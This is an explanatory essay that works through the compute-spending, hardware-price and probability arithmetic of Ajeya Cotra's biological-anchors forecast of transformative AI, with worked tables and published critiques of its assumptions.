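AlphaStar's training run took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Cotra based her price on the V100, an Nvidia chip that rented for about $1 an hour, and assumed that training would reach a third of the chip's maximum speed. If the price halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys four times as much compute by 2025, which gives the 4 × 10^17 FLOP in the table.

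Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time was a compromise between two historical trends. Prices had fallen relatively slowly from 2008 to 2018, probably because chip manufacturing was running into diminishing returns. But the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in hardware. AI Impacts describes data in which the computing performance available per dollar rose tenfold about every five years from 1940 to 2014, and every four years after 2000. At Cotra's rate, a tenfold improvement takes a little over eight years. A technical advisor had also told her that the improvement from the V100 to its successor, the A100, fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

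She then checked whether foreseeable improvements could sustain such a rate. More efficient transistors might contribute a factor of three over the next 20 years, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of six. Half of that second factor would come from placing memory closer to the processors, since moving data around accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a chip. The rest would come from calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Manufacturing and pricing would add three more factors of two. For example, if chip designs changed less often, manufacturers could spread their development costs over more units.

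Together these improvements make compute 144 times cheaper, equivalent to a halving every 2.8 years. A halving every 2.5 years would make it 256 times cheaper, so the rest has to come from improvements that Cotra could not itemize, such as optical computing. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that the listed improvements partly substitute for each other. If engineers stop finding ways to make chips faster, stable designs and mass production can still make them cheaper.

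The cap of 10^24 FLOP per dollar allows 6.4 OOM of improvement after 2025, about half as many as in the preceding 60 years. Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the industry's technical forecasts, and she considered these numbers "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the estimates in her report. They seemed solid to her until about 2040 and murky after that. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects to the price forecast and doubts that the report should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

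The rate itself has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI training, released between 2006 and 2021. Their speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The study measured 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out the gains from the less precise formats that AI developers now use. Prices for AI training have therefore probably fallen faster.

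### One budget for each year

The US economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020, so a cap of 1% would have been $210 billion. With 3% annual growth, the cap rises to about $380 billion in 2040 and $510 billion in 2050.

The simplest calculation lets both factors grow at their starting rates until they reach their caps. A logistic curve slows down earlier. One formula with the right shape is:

**OOM gained after t years = C × [2 ÷ (1 + e^(−2rt/C)) − 1]**

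Here r is the starting rate in OOM a year and C is the distance to the cap in OOM. FLOP per dollar starts so far below its cap that the slowdown only reduces its gain by 2040 from 1.81 OOM to 1.76. Spending starts only about 2.6 OOM below the 2040 cap, so the slowdown reduces its gain from 2.3 OOM to 1.8, and it reaches $65 billion instead of $181 billion. Cotra's target of $100 billion lies between these two amounts.

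| | 2025 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, constant growth up to the cap | $1 billion | $181 billion | $510 billion |
| FLOP per dollar, constant growth | 4 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^20 |
| **Budget with constant growth (FLOP)** | 4 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^32 |
| Spending, logistic growth | $1 billion | $65 billion | $246 billion |
| FLOP per dollar, logistic growth | 4 × 10^17 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^20 |
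| **Budget with logistic growth (FLOP)** | 4 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^31 |

Every version of the model gives a single budget for each year, so it treats the budget for 2050 as no less certain than the budget for 2025. Yet other people would choose very different inputs. The tournament forecasters whom Hadshar studied, for example, expected spending to double only every 8.4 years.

### What developers have actually used

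The original forecast for 2025 was close. Cotra's 2020 inputs imply 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's largest published estimate as of September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

Cotra's 2022 revision was less accurate. She raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar because the A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and training now reached about 50% of a chip's maximum speed. At that rate, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

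A calculation from the purchase price of a chip shows where the difference could come from. Epoch AI estimates the hardware cost of a run with a formula that amounts to:

**FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s ÷ purchase price) × utilization × seconds of working life**

Nvidia's H100, widely used for training in this period, provides about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes a two-year working life and 35% utilization, the share of a chip's maximum speed that training achieves. This gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's original figure. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would use up about $1 billion of H100 hardware, before electricity.

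Other assumptions give more FLOP per dollar. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the figure, and assuming a four-year working life for the chip doubles it again, to 2 × 10^18, which is still only half of the 2022 figure. Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates in 2023 and concluded that even Cotra's revised price was already inaccurate. FLOP per dollar evidently depends so much on accounting assumptions that it is a poor test of the model by itself. The size of the largest training run is a better test because measuring it doesn't require an assumption about how long a chip lasts.

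Spending rose toward $1 billion less evenly than Cotra expected. Of the 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 that Epoch AI examined, the most expensive to train was Minerva, a Google language model from mid-2022, at about $3.3 million. Even if the true cost was several times higher, it was far below the $80 million she had expected by the end of 2021. Costs then rose quickly. Dario Amodei, by then the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

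The only estimate for 2026 is informal. *My picture of the present in AI* gives about 10^27 FLOP as a reasonable figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and another frontier model known as Spud, slightly above the roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP that Cotra's original curve gives for that year.

The growth rate since 2020 looks less like the forecast. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on Epoch AI's data, puts growth in physical training compute at 3.6-fold (0.56 orders of magnitude) a year, about twice the rate in Cotra's curve. The comparison is a little unfair, since the measurements start in 2020 and her curve starts in 2025. She expected spending alone to grow fourfold a year until 2025 and assumed a sharp slowdown after that. Two years of data are too few to show whether the slowdown is happening.

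### From a company's chips to a single run

The formula "dollars times FLOP per dollar" does not show several decisions that determine how large a run a developer can carry out. The estimate for Mythos and Spud illustrates some of them. A data center drawing 300 megawatts can hold about 200,000 H100s, which together have a maximum speed of about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Running for three months at 40% utilization, they perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Running for six months would double that total on the same chips.

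According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra left out the length of training runs. This is true if spending means the cost of chips and data centers, as it does in that comparison. But Cotra's original price is the rental cost of one run, which already accounts for length because a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. A forecaster who mixes the two definitions when entering measured growth rates will either omit the effect of longer runs or count it twice.

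The length of a run also determines how much money a developer needs at the start. A three-month run uses up an eighth of a chip's two-year working life. At the prices above, the hardware for the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP run would cost around $9 billion, of which the run would use up about $1.1 billion. The $100 billion run that Cotra imagined for 2040 would need $800 billion of hardware if it had to finish in three months, and $200 billion if it could take a year. A developer would recover much of this by using the chips for other work afterward, but it would still have to finance the purchase. Stretching a run over several years would reduce the initial outlay, but the developer would have to keep using old methods and chips while its competitors adopted newer ones.

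Longer training runs and better utilization can raise the budget by only a limited amount. Utilization rose from a third to a half, a gain of 0.18 OOM, and perfect utilization would add only another 0.3. Some of the growth measured since 2020 therefore came from sources that will run out.

The other hidden assumption is how a company divides its compute between the final training run, experiments and inference, which means running finished models for users. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that 40% of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to training models for release, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference and experiments, though nobody has measured the actual split.

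The largest run's share of training compute has varied a lot. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the compute used to train notable models in 2020, and Minerva for 15% in 2022. If both this share and training's share of all AI compute are at the higher figures, the largest run would take about 18% of the industry's AI compute. At the lower figures, it would take less than 5%. The size of the largest run could change fourfold even if the total supply of compute stayed the same.

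Developers also don't always make their newest run their largest. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. The budget is the compute a developer could buy if it had good reason to, so the largest observed run is better evidence of the budget's lower bound than of its actual size. A company that expected one enormous run to produce TAI could move chips to it from inference and experiments, and the record of past runs doesn't show how much compute that would add.

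### How long the growth can last

The limit in Cotra's model is spending, and developers would reach it early if training compute kept growing at its measured pace of 3.6-fold a year. With the price of compute halving every 2.5 years, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach 1% of US GDP around the end of 2030.

Epoch AI made a similar calculation in 2023. Training costs across all 124 systems had grown about threefold a year, and at that rate a run would cost 1% of GDP in 2032. But the costs of the largest runs had grown only about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, partly because two versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo had been unusually expensive early in that period. With the slower rate and a starting cost of $380 million in 2025, the central estimate was 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062. At Cotra's starting rates, spending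 would reach the cap in about 2042.

The cap could be too low or too high. Some tournament forecasters argued that AI might expand the economy, or speed up its own development, so much that there would be no meaningful cap. But a company that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a disappointing model would struggle to raise more, and might stop well below 1% of GDP.

The supply of chips could slow growth before funding does. Kumar and Manning rely mainly on a projection in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, as the number of chips grows 1.35-fold and the performance of each chip grows 1.65-fold. The share of this stock in use for AI grows another 1.5-fold a year as developers build data centers, for a total of 3.4-fold. A share can't exceed 100%, so the total rate must eventually fall toward 2.25-fold. This would still be faster than the 1.9-fold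 growth in Cotra's curve, but a shortage would also raise prices, whereas in her model the price of compute falls on schedule no matter how much developers buy. A war over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip manufacturing takes place, could cause both supply and price to depart from the trend.

Electricity is a constraint mainly if chips stop becoming more efficient. The logistic budget for 2040 is about 1,150 times the compute that 300 megawatts can support in a three-month run. Using that budget in three months with the same chips would take around 350 gigawatts, most of the average electricity use of the United States. If energy efficiency improved 57-fold, as much as the price of compute does in Cotra's forecast, the run would need about 6 gigawatts. For comparison, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that each leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts for all its work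 in late 2025. A 6-gigawatt site would be a very large construction project, but not an implausible one with 14 years to build it.

The cap also makes the long-run forecast less sensitive to the current boom. Suppose training compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 until spending reaches 1% of GDP, and Cotra's price forecast holds throughout. In 2030 the budget would be 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP, about 1.4 OOM above her curve. After that, spending could grow only 3% a year, so the gap would shrink to about 0.8 OOM in 2040 and 0.3 OOM in 2050. The boom therefore matters most to someone who thinks the requirement is low enough for a developer to meet in the next ten years.

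## How the comparison gives a probability for each year

A diagram can show how the requirement and the budget give a probability for each year. Its horizontal axis is marked in OOM of FLOP. The requirement with 2020 algorithms is a curve above the axis, higher where a value is more likely, with a total area of 1. For a given year, the whole curve shifts left by the number of OOM that algorithmic progress has saved since 2020, and a vertical line marks that year's budget.

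Points under the curve to the left of the line are possible requirements that the budget would cover, so the area there is P(Y), the probability that a developer could afford the training run in year Y. The area to the right is Pr[requirement > budget], the probability that the developer still could not afford it, which equals 1 − P(Y). P(Y) never falls, so if a result drops from year to year, the inequality is probably the wrong way round.

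### One bell curve

The simplest choice for the requirement is a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Two numbers describe it: the median and the standard deviation, *s*, both measured in OOM. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the median and about 95% within two. The area to the left of the budget line then depends only on how many standard deviations separate the line from the median:

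**P(Y) = Φ(−gap(Y) ÷ s)**

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its center. It is 2.3% at −2, 16% at −1, 50% at 0 and 84% at +1. If the gap closes at a steady rate of *g* OOM a year, its size in year Y is:

**gap(Y) = gap(2025) − g × (Y − 2025)**

In a toy example, the gap is 10 OOM in 2025 and the standard deviation is 5 OOM. Growth in spending adds 0.15 OOM a year to the compute budget and cheaper compute adds 0.12, which are the starting rates in Cotra's model. Better algorithms lower the requirement by 0.10 OOM a year, near the slow end of her range. If all three are counted as growth in effective compute, the requirement curve stays fixed and the line marking available compute moves right by 0.37 OOM a year.

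For 2036, eleven years of growth close 4.07 OOM of the gap and leave 5.93. The budget is then 1.19 standard deviations below the median requirement, and 12% of a bell curve lies below that point. The other years work in the same way:

| Year | Remaining gap (OOM) | Budget's position (standard deviations from the median) | P(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.00 | −2.00 | 2.3% |
| 2030 | 8.15 | −1.63 | 5.2% |
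| 2036 | 5.93 | −1.19 | 11.8% |
| 2040 | 4.45 | −0.89 | 18.7% |
| 2050 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 44% |
| 2052 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 2100 | −17.75 | +3.55 | 99.98% |

The median year depends only on the size of the gap and how fast it closes. A gap of 10 OOM that closes by 0.37 OOM a year lasts 27 years, which puts the median in 2052. The spread of the bell curve determines how much probability falls long before or after that date. With a standard deviation of 2 OOM instead of 5, the median would still be 2052, but the probability by 2036 would drop from 12% to about 0.2%. A forecaster who gives an early date a serious chance in this kind of model is therefore relying on uncertainty about the requirement as much as on growth in compute.

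The example uses a gap of 10 OOM because that value reproduces Cotra's published median. In her own model, the median of the medium-horizon anchor is only about 7 OOM above the 2025 budget, but growth slows along the way, so the smaller gap takes almost as long to close. The 2052 forecast is no longer current. Astral Codex Ten describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible and the current discussion as ranging mostly from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

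### A mixture of anchors

For Cotra's mixture of six anchors, the reading-off works the same way, but once for each anchor. The probability for a year is the sum of the results, with each anchor's result multiplied by its weight:

**P(Y) = w₁ × P₁(Y) + w₂ × P₂(Y) + … + w₆ × P₆(Y)**

Here w₁ is the weight on the first anchor and P₁(Y) is the share of that anchor's distribution within the budget. The six weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10%, on "none of these", adds nothing to the probability in any year.

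A worked example for 2050 shows roughly where the probability comes from. It uses Cotra's weights and medians, the logistic budget of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, and algorithmic savings since 2020 that follow the same kind of curve and level off at her caps. It keeps her standard deviation of 5 OOM for the lifetime and evolution anchors and substitutes a round 3 OOM for the other four. It also treats every distribution as a symmetrical bell curve, although two of hers have long tails on one side.

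| Anchor | Median requirement in 2050 (FLOP) | Share within the budget | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 × 10^26 | 87% | 5% | 4.3 |
| Short horizon | 1.5 × 10^29 | 81% | 20% | 16.2 |
| Genome | 1.5 × 10^31 | 58% | 10% | 5.8 |
| Medium horizon | 6 × 10^31 | 50% | 30% | 15.0 |
| Long horizon | 6 × 10^34 | 16% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Evolution | 3 × 10^37 | 13% | 10% | 1.3 |
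| None of these | no estimate | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| **Total** | | | 100% | **45%** |

The short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors supply more than two-thirds of the total. The budget exceeds the short-horizon median by more than 2 orders of magnitude, so most of that anchor's weight counts. It has only just reached the medium-horizon median, so about half of that anchor's weight counts. The long-horizon and evolution anchors together have a quarter of the weight but contribute less than 4 points.

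The same calculation for other years comes close to the published results, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists:

| | One bell curve | Simplified mixture | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| By 2050 | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| By 2100 | almost 100% | 77% | 78% |
| Median year | 2052 | about 2053 | 2052 |

The agreement is little evidence that the forecast is right, since all three columns depend on Cotra's judgments. But it means a reader can reproduce the main results with a calculator and a table of the bell curve. The details that the simplified mixture leaves out, such as the exact shape of each distribution, change the probabilities by only a few percentage points.

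The single bell curve matches the published forecast around the middle of the century but is far off by 2100. One reason is the forecast's 10% weight on "none of these". No budget, however large, counts toward that 10%, so the forecast probability can never rise above 90%. Epoch AI gives the date for a 90% chance as later than 2100, but with these inputs the probability would not reach 90% in any year. Cotra thought a weight of up to about 25% defensible. Raising the weight to 25% and shrinking the anchors' weights in proportion would lower her probability by 2100 from 78% to 65%.

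The caps explain the rest of the difference. In the toy example, effective compute grows at a constant pace and gains almost 28 OOM by 2100. In the published model, the logistic budget gains about 9 OOM after 2025, and algorithmic progress adds between 2 and 5 OOM, depending on the anchor. By 2100 the budget is about 4 × 10^35 FLOP, below the evolution anchor's median of 10^36. In the simplified mixture, the evolution anchor contributes about 5 percentage points less than its full weight, the long-horizon anchor 4 or 5 points less, and the medium-horizon anchor 2 or 3 points less.

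A cap of this kind limits how high the probability can go. If growth in the toy example stopped once effective compute had gained 12 OOM, the budget would end up 0.4 standard deviations above the median requirement, and P(Y) would stay at 66% from then on. In the other 34% of cases, the requirement would exceed the final budget.

According to the table in Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Cotra's published curve reaches 50% in about 2052 and 75% in about 2085, 33 years later. The toy curve also reaches 50% in 2052 but takes only nine more years to reach 75%, in 2061. Two forecasts with the same median can therefore differ by decades in how much longer they imply the wait will be if transformative AI has not arrived by the median year.

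### "By 2040" and "in 2040"

Since P(Y) is cumulative, the toy example's 18.7% for 2040 includes every earlier year. The chance that the budget first reaches the requirement in 2040 is the difference between neighboring values:

**P(2040) − P(2039) = 18.7% − 16.8% = 1.9%**

On the diagram, the probability for a single year is the thin strip under the curve that the budget line crosses during that year. The strip is tallest when the line passes the median, so the yearly probability peaks in 2052, at just under 3%. Even if every number in the example is correct, a forecast of any single year has at least a 97% chance of being wrong. Longer periods are more informative. The decade from 2041 to 2050 has a probability of about 25%, which is the difference between the 44% probability by 2050 and the 18.7% probability by 2040.

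People who compare forecasts need to know whether each probability covers a single year or all years up to a date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress much as Cotra does, but uses scaling laws to derive a bound on the compute required. Epoch AI describes the result as a probability of TAI being trained during each year. Taken literally, that means a reader would have to add up the probabilities for all years to 2040 before comparing the total with Cotra's probability by 2040. Otherwise, the same forecast could seem to make TAI about a tenth as likely, as in the toy example, where the yearly figure is 1.9% and the cumulative figure is 18.7%.

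The probability for a given year also depends on when it is estimated. From 2025, the toy model gives about a 2.5% chance that the budget first reaches the requirement in 2060, and a 30% chance that the budget still falls short at the end of 2059. If it does still fall short then, the chance for 2060 becomes 2.5% divided by 30%, or about 8%. The same calculation gives 2.3% for 2040 and 5.6% for 2052. This probability keeps rising because the budget line moves along the curve at constant speed, and each year without success leaves less of the curve ahead of it.

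In the published model, a long wait has the opposite effect. The probability rises from 75% in about 2085 to 78% in 2100, so if no transformative model were affordable by 2085, the chance of one by 2100 would be only about 12% (3 points out of the remaining 25). The toy example gives 97% for the same fifteen years. The published model's chance is lower because, under Cotra's assumptions, a failure by 2085 makes it much more likely that the requirement lies beyond the caps or beyond all the anchors.

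### Updating on the absence of TAI

A forecast made for 2025 goes out of date even if its inputs remain accurate. The toy model gives a 2.7% chance that the budget covers the requirement by 2026. If TAI has not appeared, and if developers would certainly have built it as soon as they could afford to, then the requirement must be above the 2026 budget. The 2.7% to the left of the line disappears, and the remaining 97.3% has to be scaled up to 100%. The probability by 2036 becomes:

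**[P(2036) − P(2026)] ÷ [1 − P(2026)] = (11.8% − 2.7%) ÷ 97.3% = 9.3%**

Conditioning lowers the probability of TAI by 2036 from 12% to about 9%. The proportional change is largest for the nearest dates. The probability by 2030 falls by about half, from 5.2% to 2.5%, while the probability by 2050 falls only from 44% to 42%. The median moves by about half a year. Conditioning therefore matters most for deciding whether TAI could plausibly arrive soon, which was Open Philanthropy's original question.

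The assumption that developers would certainly have built an affordable TAI is too strong. If they had only an even chance of working out how to build it, the absence of TAI removes half of the 2.7%, and the probability of TAI by 2036 is 10.6%. In general, the forecaster multiplies the height of the curve at each possible requirement by the probability that nobody would have built TAI by now if that were the true requirement, then rescales the curve so that its area is 1 again. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence.

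Cotra had already made an update like this in 2020. Some anchors, especially the lifetime anchor, implied a real chance that training runs companies could already afford would be enough to produce a transformative model. She thought this unlikely, because a company would probably have trained such a model already, or at least one with a massive economic impact. Companies would have spent far more than the cost of AlphaStar if they had expected a large profit. Cotra called this an "efficient markets" argument.

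She set the probability of a requirement below 10^23 FLOP, about the size of AlphaStar's training run, to zero. Above 10^27 FLOP, she left the curve as it was. In between, the share of the curve that she kept rose in a straight line on the logarithmic scale:

**share kept = (log10 requirement − 23) ÷ 4**

The curve thus kept a quarter of its height at 10^24 FLOP, half at 10^25 and three-quarters at 10^26. At the 2020 price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the full range from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP would have cost $1 million to $10 billion. It makes sense for the evidence to weaken over that range, because it was hardly surprising that nobody did a $10 billion training run in 2020.

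The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of any other's. Cotra then rescaled each distribution to an area of 1. She also gave less weight to anchors that had put much of their probability on values she now considered refuted, which is partly why the lifetime anchor's weight is only 5%. She described the evidence against that anchor as almost a factor of two. This is somewhat more than a 30% loss implies, but she set the weights by judgment and had other reasons to doubt the anchor.

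Hobbhahn considers this update "too radical". He thought it plausible, though not the most likely outcome, that a model such as GPT-5 or a third version of Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose system, could be transformative. The more aggressive version of his own forecast gives a probability of about 15% that enough compute would be available before 2025. He calls this the hypothesis that scaling up transformers by one more order of magnitude, with some additional engineering, would be enough.

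GPT-5 has since appeared without transforming the economy, so that example now counts against him. His broader objection has held up better. The efficient-markets argument assumes that companies could have foreseen what a training run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would produce, but in 2020 nobody had trained a language model with that much compute, so they might not have known. Hobbhahn also guesses that, after the compute became available, it would take up to four years to engineer and train a model and for the model to have a transformative effect. With a four-year delay, the absence of TAI in 2026 is evidence about the 2022 budget, not the 2026 budget.

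By 2026, developers had tested much of the range of compute that Cotra could only reason about. Her curve gives a budget of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP for that year. With the algorithmic progress she assumed, that equals roughly 2 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, just above the point where her cut ended. The case against a very low requirement therefore no longer depends mainly on guesses about what companies would have tried. But it still applies only to the training methods developers have used, so a gradual cut remains more reasonable than a sharp one.

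A forecaster who repeats the update with current data should not count the same evidence twice. Cotra's published curve already includes the 2020 cut, both in the shape of each anchor and in the weights. The forecaster can remove the probability that she left below the 2026 budget, but should not lower the lifetime anchor's weight again for the reasons she gave in 2020.

The update also leaves out the evidence that rapid progress provides against very high compute requirements. It only reduces the probability of very low ones, based on the absence of TAI. Under Cotra's scaling assumptions, if the requirement were 10 OOM above her estimates, the models of 2020 would have been far behind even a fruit fly, which was hard to reconcile with what they could do. She used this to check her estimates but did not include it in the calculation. Including it would shift weight from the evolution and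 long-horizon anchors to anchors that require less compute. That would bring the dates forward, while the existing update can only move them later.

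## What changes when every input is a distribution

Cotra gave spending, the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress one value each, although she was unsure of all three. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who cataloged algorithmic innovations) makes this his main criticism in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Readers may think the wide curve around her median of 2052 shows all of her uncertainty, but it leaves out her uncertainty about those three inputs.

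Barnett accepts that Cotra never presented the curve as her complete view. He is concerned about conclusions others drew from it, such as Karnofsky's remark that even the highest requirements would probably become affordable this century. Barnett attributes that result mainly to the assumption that the price of compute keeps halving every 2.5 years for about fifty years. Before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his mind much.

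Barnett also thought the price assumption was too optimistic. By one estimate, prices had halved about every 3.5 years over the preceding decade, and growth in supercomputer performance had slowed too. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors also used proportionally less power. He expected a halving time of three to four years or longer, and gave about a 20% chance that progress would speed up within twenty years and keep the faster pace for another thirty. For both reasons, he concluded that the curve should be wider and later.

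In the toy example, where the gap starts at 10 OOM, slower hardware progress alone moves the median only from 2052 to 2055. A halving time of 3.5 years adds 0.086 OOM a year to the budget instead of 0.12, so total growth falls from 0.37 to about 0.34 OOM a year. If algorithmic progress also slowed in the same proportion, the median would be about 2057.

Later evidence counts against the slower rate. One commenter had already suggested that specialized chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic would make the price of compute fall faster for AI training than for computing in general. Hobbhahn had also predicted slower hardware progress, but withdrew that prediction in later notes to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He had relied on figures for 32-bit arithmetic, which miss the gains from lower precision and from tensor cores, the parts of a chip specialized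 for multiplying matrices.

The point about single guesses doesn't depend on the hardware forecast. In the discussion of her draft, Cotra agreed that a proper model would include wide uncertainty about algorithmic progress, and she counted this among the few most important directions for further work. Hobbhahn wanted to replace the fixed halving times for both price and algorithms with distributions that change over time. Without these, he widened his forecast by hand. His adapted model gave a median of about 2036 and a 75% chance by 2052, while his personal estimates were 2041 and 2058. An adjustment like this mixes extra uncertainty with reasons for delay, such as wars and recessions, and a reader can't separate the two.

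A different commenter challenged the direction of Barnett's conclusion. Adding uncertainty to Cotra's distribution thickens the left tail as well as the right, so someone who accepts the criticism should raise the probability of TAI by 2030. The toy example can show how large that increase should be.

### Uncertain growth in the toy example

Suppose that the gap closes at a constant rate that nobody knows exactly. The rate has a bell curve with a mean of 0.37 OOM a year and a standard deviation of *s*. After *t* years, an error of *s* in the rate has grown into an error of *s* × *t* in the budget. The requirement still has its own standard deviation of 5 OOM. When two uncertain quantities are independent, their squared standard deviations add up, so:

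**total spread after t years = √(25 + s²t²)**

**P(Y) = Φ[(0.37t − 10) ÷ √(25 + s²t²)]**

With *s* at zero, this is the earlier formula. The other columns show what happens as the rate becomes less certain:

| P(Y) by | Growth known exactly | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 2035 | 10% | 11% | 14% | 19% |
| 2052 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2075 | 96% | 89% | 70% | 63% |
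| 2100 | almost 100% | 98% | 78% | 68% |

The commenter was right about the early tail, since every figure before 2052 rises or stays level. Barnett was right that the curve understates the uncertainty, but in this example extra spread doesn't move the median. Later dates would have to come from a lower average growth rate.

The realistic spread depends on which measurements of algorithmic progress a forecaster trusts. If the twofold-to-sixfold range for text prediction is a 90% interval, the standard deviation is about 0.15 OOM a year. Epoch AI's much wider range from many tests, treated the same way, gives about 0.5. Uncertainty about spending and hardware would add to either figure.

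With *s* at 0.1, the 2030 figure hardly moves because an error of 0.1 OOM a year adds up to only half an OOM over five years, compared with 5 OOM of uncertainty about the requirement. The two uncertainties become equal when *s* × *t* reaches 5, which takes 50 years at 0.1, about 17 years at 0.3 and 10 years at 0.5. So for a question about the next decade, it was sensible for Cotra to spend most of her effort on the requirement, provided that her growth rates were about right on average.

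If the distribution for the requirement were narrower, uncertainty about growth would affect the forecast much sooner. With a standard deviation of 2 OOM for the requirement, the probability by 2035 would be 0.08% if the growth rate were known and 4% if *s* were 0.3, about fifty times as high. A forecaster who becomes more confident about the requirement therefore has to estimate the other inputs more carefully.

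The formula has a flaw at high values of *s*. A bell curve with a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a 23% chance that the rate is negative, in which case effective compute shrinks forever, so the probabilities in the last column can never rise above 77%. A distribution restricted to positive rates would avoid this and be more realistic, though the probabilities for later years would still fall well below those for a known rate.

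Adding spread also does little to correct a forecast whose central value is wrong. Suppose the true rate is 0.74 OOM a year, twice the assumed mean. The correct probability by 2035 is then 30%. A forecaster with a single guess of 0.37 gives 10%, and one who adds a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 11%. The second forecaster's distribution puts the true rate almost four standard deviations above the mean and gives a rate at least that high a chance of about one in 10,000. The combined growth measured since 2020, roughly 0.56 OOM a year for physical compute plus 0.45 or more for algorithms, is even farther from the mean. A distribution would have helped only if it had been wide enough to include rates that looked implausible in 2020.

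### Why slow growth costs more years than fast growth saves

In the toy table, the extra uncertainty looks roughly symmetrical, because it pulls probabilities toward 50% from both sides. Measured in years, it is lopsided. If the gap is exactly 10 OOM and closes at a rate of *g*, the wait is 10 ÷ *g* years:

| Growth (OOM a year) | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 18 | 2043 |
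| 0.47 | 21 | 2046 |
| 0.37 | 27 | 2052 |
| 0.27 | 37 | 2062 |
| 0.17 | 59 | 2084 |

Growth that is 0.2 OOM a year faster than expected makes the date 9 years earlier, while growth that is 0.2 OOM a year slower makes it 32 years later. Symmetrical uncertainty about the rate therefore produces a long tail of late dates, so the average date is later than the median, and the median is later than the most likely year.

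The full toy example behaves the same way. With a known growth rate, the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2035 to 2069. A standard deviation of 0.1 makes the early end only a few months earlier but the late end eight years later, at 2077. At 0.3, the cumulative probability never reaches 90%, so the range has no upper end. This is the strongest support for Barnett's complaint. Anyone who uses the 75th or 90th percentile of Cotra's curve to plan for a late arrival is relying on growth rates holding for many decades.

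Barnett later published his own distribution with this shape in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, written in May 2023. His most likely year for TAI is 2029, but his median is 2045. He gives an 18% chance by 2030, 34% by 2035 and 78% by 2100. The skew comes from uncertain growth and also from his allowance for regulation and for the possibility that the model was wrong. Assuming no serious delays, he expected TAI within 15 years.

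### Inputs that move together

The toy formula lumps spending, prices and algorithms into one rate. A forecaster who gives each its own distribution must also decide whether surprises in one tend to come with surprises in another. For two growth rates with standard deviations *a* and *b* and a correlation of *ρ*, the spread of their sum is:

**s = √(a² + b² + 2ρab)**

A correlation of 1 means two quantities always move together, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one rises exactly as the other falls. Suppose physical compute and algorithmic eficiency each have a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.28 and the toy probability by 2035 is 14%. If they always move together, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the probability is 16%. If they offset each other perfectly, the uncertainty cancels and the probability returns to 10%.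 The correlation matters more for 2075, when the probability is 71% if they are independent, 66% if they move together, and 96% if they offset each other.

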